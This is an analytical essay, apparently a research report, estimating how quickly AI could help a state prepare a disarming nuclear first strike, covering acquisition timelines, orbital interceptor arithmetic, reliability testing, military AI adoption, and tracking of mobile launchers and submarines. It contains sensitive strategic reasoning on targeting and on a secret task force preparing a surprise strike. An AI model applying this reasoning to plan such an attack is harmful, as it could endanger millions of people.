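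Sentinel is the planned replacement for America's land-based nuclear missiles. The Air Force began development in September 2020. In January 2024 it reported a cost increase so large that the law required the Pentagon to reassess the programme. The Pentagon decided to continue but ordered a restructuring. The Air Force scheduled a second decision to start development for December 2026, more than six years after the first. It expects to launch a test missile from a pad in 2027 and from a silo in 2030, and to field Sentinel in the early 2030s.

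Much of the difficulty is in the launch silos and control centres, which the Air Force has to replace along with the missile. In early 2026 their designs were still unfinished, and programmers had written only about 18 per cent of the software.

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, comes closest to the interceptors on Pimpale's list. When President Trump announced the design in May 2025, he said it would be complete in about three years. By November 2026 the Pentagon was aiming to have only an initial capability in the summer of 2028, about three years after the announcement, and to complete the system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

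Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025, and its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, says all of its funding is under contract. She also says the command system "passed with flying colors" in several tests, though the Pentagon has released few details. Money for later years is less certain. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a special one-time bill. Senators objected to relying on one-time money and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead. In August the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, had warned that uncertainty over funding could cause the programme to fail.

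Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) lists the price, partisan disputes and the programme's close association with Trump as threats to its survival. An attacker that needed a decade to build a missile shield would have to keep its government committed for that long, which is easier in some political systems than in others.

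The main technical difficulty is the interceptors in space. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these as satellites that ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning, and calls them the most contentious part of the programme. Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026) notes that they do not yet exist.

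Even a finished Golden Dome might not be enough for a disarming strike. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) says the system is meant to stop attacks on U.S. leadership and attacks by rogue states. That is a smaller task than stopping a large Russian retaliation, although a shield built for the smaller task could still help against weapons that survived a first strike.

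### What the reforms have changed

American officials know their system is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes the waste as "billions of dollars and decades of time". In April 2025 Trump ordered an overhaul, and in November the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy. Congress added its own changes in the defence act for 2026.

The strategy directs officials to manage related weapons as a group; previously, they managed each programme separately. It also encourages designs with replaceable parts and lets programmes adapt their testing to their size and type. Congress put more emphasis on commercial products.

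The Pentagon wants to explore a new route for buying "kill chains", the linked sensors, networks and weapons that find and destroy a target, which a disarming strike would need. According to the strategy, no fully funded route exists for using commercial products to deliver a kill chain within 24 months of a request. Such a route, if it worked, could greatly shorten the time needed to connect existing satellites to existing missiles. It would do less to speed up the delivery of equipment that nobody sells commercially, such as orbital interceptors.

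The reforms had produced little measurable speed-up by mid-2026. GAO's average timeline for major programmes rose again, to just over 12 years, and most of the programmes it surveyed had not replaced staff who left. But much of GAO's information dates from January 2026, only two months after the strategy appeared, so it is weak evidence of whether the reforms will work.

Reorganisation can also cause delays. In September 2025 the Secretary of the Navy created an office for robotic systems and paused all new decisions and contracts for them while officials planned the change. In January 2026 officials were still working on the plan.

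### How fast China buys weapons

China might build a disarming force faster. Pimpale considers China a possible attacker and cites its greater industrial capacity. In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, then a senior US Air Force procurement official, said China was acquiring weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. He published no data to support this.

China can build missile silos and satellites quickly. Satellite images showed work on the first of three large missile fields in 2020, and the Pentagon judged that China had probably finished all three in 2022, with at least 300 silos in total. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told Congress in early 2024 that China had more than 359 surveillance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018.

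Other Chinese projects have taken much longer. At the end of 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded a little over 100 missiles into the new silos, about three years after finishing construction. China launched the first of its current missile submarines in 2004, but the Pentagon dates their first deterrent patrols to around 2015. The company behind Qianfan, a Chinese rival to Starlink, planned to have 648 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025 but had launched only 108.

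Comparisons with the United States also tend to overstate China's speed. American programmes have a public starting date, whereas outsiders often learn of a Chinese programme only when they see a construction site or a test, so their estimates leave out the earlier years of design. China's record suggests a large advantage in construction and in producing more units of an established design, but it gives much less reason to expect that China could field a new kind of weapon several times as fast as the United States.

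### How long 100,000 interceptors would take

So many interceptors are needed because satellites in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. Each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. Suppose an interceptor can reach any missile launched within 600 kilometres of the point beneath it. It then covers an area of about 1.1 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so on average only one interceptor in 450 is within reach of a given launch site.

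A fleet of 100,000 would then have about 220 interceptors in position, enough to fire once at each of 220 missiles. A fleet of 10,000 would have 22, only slightly more than the 16 missiles on one of Russia's newest submarines. Better orbits would improve these figures somewhat. Missiles from surviving submarines in different oceans would also face different interceptors, so the number of interceptors needed depends mainly on how many missiles might take off together from one area. In a shorter article, Pimpale writes of tens of thousands of interceptors, and Scoles writes of thousands for Golden Dome.

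SpaceX makes more satellites than anyone else, and it launched about 3,000 Starlink communications satellites in 2025. At that rate, launching 100,000 interceptors would take 33 years, but the fleet would stop growing at about 15,000 if interceptors lasted about five years, as Starlink satellites do. After the fifth year, each new interceptor would only replace one that had worn out.

Launch capacity leads to a similar result. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket can lift about 17 tonnes at a time and flew about 165 times in 2025. If an interceptor weighs one tonne, including the satellite that carries it, those flights could have lifted around 2,800 interceptors if they had carried nothing else.

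Starship, the much larger reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, should carry about 100 tonnes. Environmental reviews for its launch sites in Texas and Florida cover up to 145 flights a year in total. In 2020, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, described a goal of flying each Starship about three times a day, or roughly 1,000 times a year.

| Assumed yearly rate | Interceptors a year | Years to launch 100,000 | Largest fleet if each lasts five years |
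|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellites launched in 2025 | 3,000 | 33 | 15,000 |
| 165 Falcon 9 flights | 2,800 | 36 | 14,000 |
| 145 Starship flights | 14,500 | 7 | 72,500 |
| 1,000 Starship flights | 100,000 | 1 | 500,000 |

If Musk achieved his goal, a single Starship could launch the whole fleet in a year, and manufacturing would become the main limit. To keep 100,000 interceptors in orbit, the attacker would have to make 20,000 a year, nearly seven times the number of Starlinks launched in 2025. SpaceX took five years to raise that number less than fourfold, from about 830 in 2020, although each satellite also became much heavier. An interceptor needs powerful small engines and a sensor that can home in on a missile, and neither has a large civilian market to pay for the first factories.

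The launch time depends heavily on the interceptor's weight. If each interceptor weighed 250 kilograms, Falcon 9 rockets alone could launch 100,000 in about nine years. The time depends even more on how many missiles the first strike misses. An attacker that expected to miss very few might settle for 10,000 interceptors, which it could launch in a little over three years at Starlink's rate. But those three years would begin only once it had a working design and a factory to build it.

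### Rules, factories and rockets

A government could remove some of these delays by changing its own rules. It could approve a requirement in a week, award a contract without competition and promise money for ten years. It could also lift a legal limit on rocket flights, though this would help only if it had enough rockets to fly more often.

The middle tier of acquisition frees programmes from many of the usual procedures, so it offers some evidence of what cutting them would do. The F-15EX, which used proven technology and an existing production line, moved through it quickly. GAO found that nine of the programmes that entered with several immature technologies had made little progress in developing them. Cutting procedures seems to save years when a product is nearly ready, but much less time when engineers still have to develop the technology.

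Shortages of parts, workers and factory space would remain. A simpler contract wouldn't have let Orca's makers build its pressure vessels any sooner. A separate group of missile-tracking satellites was delayed by eight months, partly because suppliers were slow to assemble circuit boards. Expanding factories and training welders takes time, even with enough money. The US Navy is already spending billions of dollars on its submarine suppliers, but the shipyards are still behind even their recovery plans.

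Waiting for a rocket can delay equipment that is otherwise ready. The Space Force finished a new missile-warning satellite in January 2026 but could not launch it before October because other satellites were ahead of it in the queue. At the time, only two companies were certified to launch American national security satellites. The government could relax the certification rule, but it would then risk losing expensive satellites on less proven rockets.

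Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost, and lower costs would not shorten all of these delays equally. His example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price has to cover research and testing. If AI did most of that work, an attacker could buy many more satellites for the same money, but would still have to wait for the parts to arrive, for workers to assemble them and for a rocket to carry the satellites into orbit.

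## Testing AI systems and fitting them into forces and doctrine

An attacker that has built its sensors and weapons still has to find out whether they work. A disarming strike leaves no chance to correct faults, so a careful leader would want strong evidence beforehand. Simple statistics show how many trials that would take.

### How many trials it takes

Call the chance that a system works on any one attempt its reliability, R. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. Suppose testers want to be confident, to a level C, that the reliability is at least R. They need a run of successes so long that a less reliable system would have a chance of no more than 1 − C of completing it. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the number of trials, all of which must succeed:

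n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 90 per cent reliability and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), or 28.4, so the testers need 29 trials. For 99 per cent reliability they need 299. A single failure raises these numbers to 46 and 473.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock used the formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers, whose crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone and would need other methods.

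As Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the trials. AI software rarely stays the same for long. If a developer retrains a submarine detector after it misses a boat, it becomes a different detector and, strictly speaking, the count returns to zero. A rival can also change the conditions, for example by fitting its submarines with quieter pumps.

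An attacker has to succeed against many targets at once, so each part of the attack must be very reliable. If a rival has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all five is only 59 per cent, assuming the outcomes are independent.

| Chance of finding one submarine | Trials without a failure, for 95 per cent confidence | Chance of finding all five |
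|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 59% |
| 99% | 299 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99.5% |

Engineers seldom rely on trials alone, because they also understand how the parts work. A new bridge, for example, doesn't need hundreds of test crossings. Developers have much less of this knowledge about AI trained on examples, and often can't explain why it recognises one truck and misses another.

### The missile-defence record

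The United States has tested its interceptors against intercontinental missiles far less often than the formula would require. Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, list 19 attempts between October 1999 and March 2019, about one a year. Ten succeeded and eight failed. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, counts the other as a hit, but the Pentagon's test office judged that the interceptor had struck only a glancing blow and scored it as "no kill".

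Most of the failures had mundane causes. Two interceptors never left the ground. In three other tests the kill vehicle, the part that rams the warhead, did not separate from its rocket. Lewis and Grego give costs for some of the tests, ranging from about $210 million to $360 million each.

The last three tests on their list all succeeded. By the formula, three successes in a row show with 95 per cent confidence only that the interceptor works more than 37 per cent of the time. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* describes a further test in December 2023. Counting it as a fourth success raises the figure to 47 per cent, and even that requires treating several versions of the kill vehicle as the same. At one test a year, 29 successes in a row would take 29 years, and 299 would take almost three centuries and cost more than $60 billion.

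The totals look better if they include interceptors for shorter-range missiles. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) lists 86 hits in 105 attempts for interceptors of all kinds since 2001, or nearly six attempts a year. By late 2021 the agency had raised its count to 92 hits in 112 attempts, only seven more attempts in about three years.

The agency now wants to test more often, and its director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told Congress in April that it plans at least one opportunity for testing each quarter. If each one were used for an attempt by the same type of interceptor, 29 attempts would take about seven years and 299 would take about 75. But the agency plans far fewer flights for the next interceptor, with one experimental flight in 2028 and two flights of the complete missile in 2029, before delivery to the armed forces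 in 2030 (Collins 2026).

Governments do field weapons with little evidence that they work. The Missile Defense Agency installed a large new radar in Alaska in late 2021, but the radar did not track a realistic intercontinental target in a live test until June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). The Space Force took over the radar in February 2026. Fielding first and testing later makes sense for a defender, since a radar that might not work is better than none and does little harm if it fails.

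An attacker that counts on interceptors to stop the missiles that survive its strike has more to lose. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) argues that a defence against nuclear missiles is decisive only if it is nearly perfect, and that no system has yet been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats. The Pentagon's test office is more favourable, saying the American system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Neither assessment would reassure a leader who expected Russia to retaliate, even with a reduced force.

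### What an attacker could rehearse

An attacker could test most parts of a disarming strike separately. It could fire missiles on a test range, hunt for its own submarines and trucks, and drill its staff in mock command posts. It could even practise finding the real targets. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War because the boats were fairly noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

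But the attacker would learn only slowly whether its tracking was correct. Suppose its software appears to track a submarine continuously through a two-month patrol. The attacker can check the track when the submarine returns to port, where satellites can see it. If the rival completes 12 patrols a year, the attacker gets 12 checks. At that rate, 29 successes would take nearly two and a half years and 299 would take almost 25, however quickly AI had written the software. Trials against the attacker's own submarines would be faster, but those submarines make different sounds, and their crews may hide in different ways.

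The rival would probably also behave differently in a crisis than on an ordinary patrol, and the attacker has never seen how the rival's forces respond to a disarming strike. Warning systems have a similar problem. Scharre told Rodriguez that engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no good way to check an AI system meant to warn of a surprise nuclear attack, because they have no examples of one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. Soviet intelligence officers got credit for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones.

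Nobody can rehearse the complete strike on the real targets, since the rival could mistake a convincing rehearsal for the real thing. Malware meant for a rival's command network has the same limitation, because testing it there might look like the start of a war.

States have relied on nuclear plans that they never tested in full. The United States has only once tested a nuclear missile from launch to explosion, when a submarine fired a Polaris missile in 1962. Untested plans can still deter an enemy who thinks they might work, but leaders would have to be convinced that a disarming strike would succeed before launching one. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an assurance that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, since the president would also have to be certain that the AI had identified every decoy.

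Simulation can partly substitute for real tests. Planners can simulate a strike thousands of times, varying the weather, the rival's alert level and the number of missiles that fail. This would expose mistakes in timing and show which parts of the plan mattered most. But 10,000 simulated successes are much weaker evidence than 10,000 real ones, because every run shares the same assumptions. If the planners have the wrong figure for how quietly a submarine moves, every run will contain that error.

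Missile defence shows how much simulation depends on real tests. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2025, says testers need realistic intercept flights to check that their computer models are accurate. Testers still lacked an independently approved model of the Patriot system and had not validated their models of debris from interceptions. The report also says rivals develop new missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency can build targets and models to represent them.

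The Missile Defense Agency had been building a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, which DOT&E considers necessary for a full assessment. The agency withdrew its funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. AI might make such simulations much cheaper to write, but they would still need to be checked against real-world measurements. None of the homeland-defence tests that DOT&E lists for fiscal year 2025 included an attempted interception. The closest was a test in which the new Alaskan radar tracked a real target and the rest of the system simulated the shot.

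Real attacks provide some of the missing data. The Missile Defense Agency has analysed how its systems performed in recent combat. DOT&E calls this analysis "highly valuable" and says it has helped improve software and tactics. But the missiles Iran fired at Israel had much shorter ranges than those Russia or China would use against the United States, and they carried no nuclear warheads.

### Getting a working model into a unit

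Even a thoroughly tested system is of little use until a unit can operate it. Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, and he compared armed forces that cannot absorb a technology to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought leaders had enough information about AI but did not yet believe in it at a gut level. For this reason, some experts wanted commanders and operators to train with it directly.

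Danzig bases this judgement on experience and doesn't estimate how long assimilation takes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) is more detailed, describing eight bottlenecks: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, company staff, academics and people with experience of the war in Ukraine for the Carnegie Endowment. He uses autonomous drones as his example because they are among the hardest AI systems to adopt.

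Integration means getting a unit to use a new system well. Software that finds missile trucks in satellite pictures, for example, first needs the pictures, which may sit on several classified networks that do not share data. Someone also has to label many of the pictures so that the software can learn what a truck looks like. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described its data as scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". The Navy was saving only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produced.

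Security officials then have to approve the software before it can run on a secret network. They check what it connects to, who can see its results and whether an update could let a spy in. A major new version may need another review, which is awkward because AI developers release new versions every few months.

The software must also work with equipment designed long before it existed. A targeting computer may accept coordinates only in a particular format, or need a person to type them in. Steckler saw a similar problem when the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drone's controls did not fit smoothly into the Apache's cockpit, and the crew was already too busy to deal with the faults.

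Operators need training as well. The Army spends at least a year preparing someone to fly one of its larger drones on real missions. Courses for small drones last from two days to three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective. An analyst might learn to use truck-finding software in a day but need much longer to recognise when it is wrong.

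Finally, the unit has to change its procedures, and its commander has to trust the result. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship postponed an update containing AI software because he was unsure about using it in combat. Commanders in a disarming strike would have even more reason to be cautious, since they would be relying on AI to protect their whole country rather than one ship, and one cautious admiral could delay everyone else.

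### The other seven bottlenecks

Many technical problems arise because battlefields differ from laboratories. The best object-recognition models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Marines once evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine use inflatable decoys and heat-masking cloaks. Still, AI can be useful well before it works perfectly. Steckler cites a 2025 study in which AI navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. That is a huge gain for cheap drones, but missing a fifth of a rival's missile trucks would be disastrous for an attacker.

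Military culture can delay good ideas and prolong bad ones. The Army paired drones with helicopters successfully in Iraq in 2006 but did little to build on that success. When it tried again in 2014, it chose the Shadow, a drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the weather that Apaches could. Units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the scheme. Officers who reported success won promotion, and junior leaders had few ways to object.

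The bureaucratic obstacles are mostly the contracts and approvals involved in buying weapons. Steckler adds that reform has also caused problems. The Pentagon abolished its slow process for setting requirements, but this left companies less certain about what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, including people who knew how to get things approved.

Politics affects which programmes get money. For more than a decade, Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone the service wanted to replace. When Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asked a congressional committee for room to experiment, its members demanded a line-by-line account of his budget. Employees of AI companies can also object, as they did in 2026 over contracts for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

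Steckler reports that Chinese companies supply 90 per cent of the American commercial drone market and many of the parts in military drones. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States costs about 100 times as much, because American weapons are not allowed to contain Chinese components. A company that builds uncrewed ships told Steckler it was competing with builders of AI datacentres, who want the same engines for their generators. AI may therefore speed up weapon design while demand from datacentres makes some parts harder to buy.

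Testing has delayed systems whose early development was fast. The US Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter called the Fire Scout in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. The manufacturer of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, won its contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995. The Army did not receive its first system until 2008, after years of failures that the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control.

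A government can shorten tests for cheap equipment. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve a drone and can now do it in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a drone doesn't work, "we simply stop using it". An attacker can't do that if it discovers a fault during a disarming strike. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. The cut may let weapons reach units sooner, but it gives leaders less evidence that the weapons work.

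Oversight covers the decisions people still make once a unit has an AI system. American pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s could wait five minutes for permission to fire, while some in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour. Leaders planning a disarming strike could make most of these decisions in advance, but they would still have to decide whether to continue if they lost track of a submarine at the last moment.

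Steckler shows convincingly that any of the eight obstacles can delay a military technology. He doesn't measure how much time each adds, and most of his examples come from American forces that were under little pressure to hurry. He expects software to be easier to adopt than drones, though he thinks it will face the same problems of trust, culture and integration.

### Maven, Replicator and GenAI.mil

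Three Pentagon programmes with known dates show how widely adoption times can vary. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Thousands of Google employees protested against Google's work on the project in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

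An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, which simplified the operators' work, raised it to 5,000, according to the official. These figures do not measure how many targets staff identify correctly.

Connecting Maven to the data, networks and people it needed took years, but the military could then add a much better model to the same platform. This weakens any forecast that treats Maven's nine years as the normal delay for military AI. A state that already has such a platform could probably give its analysts a new model within months, but it would still need to find out whether the model was good enough for a disarming strike.

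The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Each Switchblade cost about $100,000, while many Ukrainian attack drones cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main reason for the shortfall. The programme had no budget line, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its explosive. Limited manufacturing capacity also held back deliveries. Units that received drones got no new doctrine on how to use them.

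GenAI.mil spread much faster. The Pentagon opened the website in December 2025 to give its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. More than a million people had used it within about two months.

Staff could adopt the chatbot quickly because, like other office chatbots, it needed little new money or equipment. They used it for unclassified work, so the Pentagon did not have to connect it to a weapon or a secret sensor. Each person could also start using it without waiting for a colleague to adopt it.

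Replicator needed factories and trained crews. Maven needed good data, classified networks and several groups of people who would act on its results. One person logging in alone could not get much benefit from either. The same is true of almost everything in a disarming strike, so GenAI.mil is a poor guide to how quickly a state could prepare one.

Militaries also get access to chatbots faster than they agree on how to use them. In January 2026, while the Pentagon was planning to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano 2026) was still urging it to write doctrine on where AI should inform commanders' decisions. Scharre argues that in most military revolutions the winners are those who work out the best way to use a technology, even if others had it first. An attacker preparing a disarming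 strike, though, would need to work out only that one use of AI.

### A small force for one mission

Most of this evidence is about large organisations adopting AI. But a leader planning a disarming strike could secretly gather a few hundred analysts, engineers and planners, give them the best AI available and have them prepare a single operation, without changing how every infantry battalion fights. Such a group could avoid many of the delays that Steckler describes, which is a serious objection to the argument from slow adoption.

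Its members could be volunteers who already believed in the technology. A secret budget would spare them most arguments in the legislature, and they would need one detailed plan rather than new doctrine for the whole force. They might not even have to retrain the missile crews, who already practise firing at whatever coordinates they receive and would not need to know that AI had found the targets.

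Small units have adopted new methods quickly. In 2006 ODIN, an American task force in Iraq, sent drones and Apache helicopters out together. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade said this raised the success rate of missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army then failed to spread the method, but a disarming strike might need only one such unit to use it. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later.

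The closest precedent is the 509th Composite Group, the unit that dropped the atomic bombs. The US Army Air Forces formed it in December 1944 with about 1,800 people. It bombed Hiroshima less than eight months later, without the rest of the air force having to change.

All three groups built on existing equipment, designs or bases. ODIN used helicopters and drones that the Army owned, and SpektreWorks copied an Iranian design proven in war. The 509th flew modified B-29 bombers from an island base that other units had captured and built. It also practised over Japan, dropping conventional bombs with the same shape as the plutonium weapon. A peacetime attacker couldn't rehearse by bombing its rival.

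A small group avoids the delays of persuading and retraining a large organisation, but it still has to wait for equipment. It could not manufacture and launch thousands of interceptors by itself, or run a fleet of underwater drones across several oceans. Once it brought in shipyards, rocket companies and thousands of sailors, it would no longer be small and would have trouble staying secret.

Testing would not become much quicker either, because the group would still have to wait for submarines to return from patrol before comparing its tracks with their actual routes. Secrecy might make testing harder, because the group could not easily borrow a navy's ships for trials or ask outside experts to look for mistakes. A few people who had staked their careers on one plan might also be too ready to believe it would work.

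The objection is strongest if AI can find the rival's forces using satellites and underwater sensors that the attacker already has. The attacker would then strike without warning in peacetime, when the rival has the fewest weapons hidden. It would use its existing missiles and accept the risk that some of the rival's weapons would survive. Nobody knows whether existing sensors collect enough information to follow every submarine, and analysis cannot recover sounds that the sensors did not pick up.

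If they do collect enough, the fielding time could shrink to the two or three years needed to check the software against real patrols, or to a few months for a leader willing to gamble. Secrecy would lengthen the warning lag, and governments can keep a technical discovery secret for a long time. Pruet and colleagues note that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic, and hid it for years. If a small force took two years to prepare and the rival took three to notice, the attacker would be ready a year before the rival began to respond.

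## Methods that need little new hardware

Software is the quickest part of a disarming strike to field, because a state can install a finished program on thousands of computers in a day. If better software let a state find a rival's hidden weapons or stop its launch orders, the state could use the satellites, sonar and missiles it already has instead of waiting to build and deploy more. AI might make this possible by extracting more from intelligence the state already collects, or by helping it break into the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

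### From raw data to an aim point

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. It probably also has many pictures of Chinese mobile launchers, since China parades them through Beijing. He considers finding launchers in this material a classic pattern-recognition problem that AI handles well. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, argues that navies also have plenty of good sensors for finding submarines, but that they produce too much messy data for people to sort.

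Suppose a radar satellite records a truck on a road in Siberia. Software has to decide whether the truck is a missile launcher or a logging truck, perhaps by checking for military radio signals from the same road. It then has to follow the truck and predict where it will be when a missile arrives. Someone must send the coordinates to a missile crew, and a leader must order the attack. AI helps with some of these steps far more than others.

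| Step | What AI can do with existing equipment | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Point sensors at the likeliest places | New sensors, where present ones see nothing |
| Combine data | Match records from different sources | Faster links between secret networks, and authority to share |
| Identify the target | Nearly all the work, if the data contain a usable signal | New sensors, if they do not |
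| Track it | Predict its route between sightings | More frequent sightings, usually from new sensors |
| Set the aim point | Calculate it in seconds | A faster link to the missile crew |
| Order the attack | Present the evidence | The national leader's authority, perhaps in advance |

The aim point differs from the original location because the target keeps moving. In the simplest case, the attacker has to cover a circle of radius

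r = e + vt

where e is the error in the sighting, v is the target's speed and t is the time from the sighting to the missile's arrival. Imagine a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour. A satellite picture shows its position almost exactly, but the picture waits an hour for an analyst, the order takes five minutes and the missile flies for ten. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 50 kilometres. If AI reads the picture in one minute, the radius falls to about 11 kilometres and the area shrinks by a factor of 22.

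Software alone would produce that gain. The gain matters because, as Winter-Levy explains, most unclassified studies assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and no state has unlimited warheads. But the order and the missile's flight account for nearly all of the remaining 11 kilometres, and better analysis doesn't shorten either. An attacker with a large arsenal can partly make up for poor information. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could track China's launchers continuously, but still concluded that they were not certain to survive an American nuclear attack.

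The main obstacle to destroying submarines is the error in the first estimate of their position. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, reports that even at their peak, fixed listening arrays such as the American SOSUS could only locate a submarine to within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Aircraft then had to search that area. Covering it with one-megaton depth charges, each lethal to a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres, would take more than 700, even if the submarine stayed still and the explosions never overlapped. AI would have to make the search radius 27 times smaller for one charge to be enough.

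### What existing sensors cannot see

Better analysis helps only if a sensor has recorded something that distinguishes the target from its background. Sometimes sensors record this information before anyone knows how to use it. Most radar satellites used to be unable to image moving vehicles, but Pimpale reports that better signal processing now lets even commercial satellites image a moving truck.

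Other gaps are physical. Satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. A research proposal on tracking mobile missiles, which the Stanton Foundation (2021) released as a sample grant application, describes the gaps at night and under cloud as crucial and radar in space as a way to close them. Pimpale, drawing on a 2025 study by Thomas MacDonald, writes that radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. In that time a launcher could drive 20 kilometres or reach a shelter. Radar satellites also look sideways, so mountains cast shadows in their images, and many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains. An attacker could wait for a clear day, but would need clear skies over all the patrol areas at once.

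These gaps matter much less in peacetime, when the launchers are in their known garrisons and AI would mainly help confirm that none had left.

Submarines are much harder to find. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, but Stefanick (2025) finds no available evidence in *Undersea nuclear forces* that they can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines that stay deep and move slowly. They also cannot detect submarines beneath sea ice, where Russian submarines often operate.

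Magnetic detectors can sense a submarine's steel hull, but conventional ones work only within a few hundred metres. The magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive has only ten times the range. According to an article from City St George's, a university in London, quantum magnetometers should improve sensitivity by orders of magnitude and, with other new sensors, make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. But *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, argues that it is hard to tell whether a change in the magnetic field comes from a submarine or from natural noise. More sensitive detectors would pick up more of both, and they would also be new hardware.

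AI has the best chance of finding submarines by sound. Passive sonar listens without emitting anything, and navies already have many recordings. But submarines have become quieter and the oceans noisier, and Stefanick writes that detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

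Software that listens for submarines has to balance missed detections against false alarms. Stefanick estimates that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If software makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of them, it produces 24 false alarms a day, when the rival may have only a handful of submarines at sea. Stricter software produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the faint sounds that quiet submarines make.

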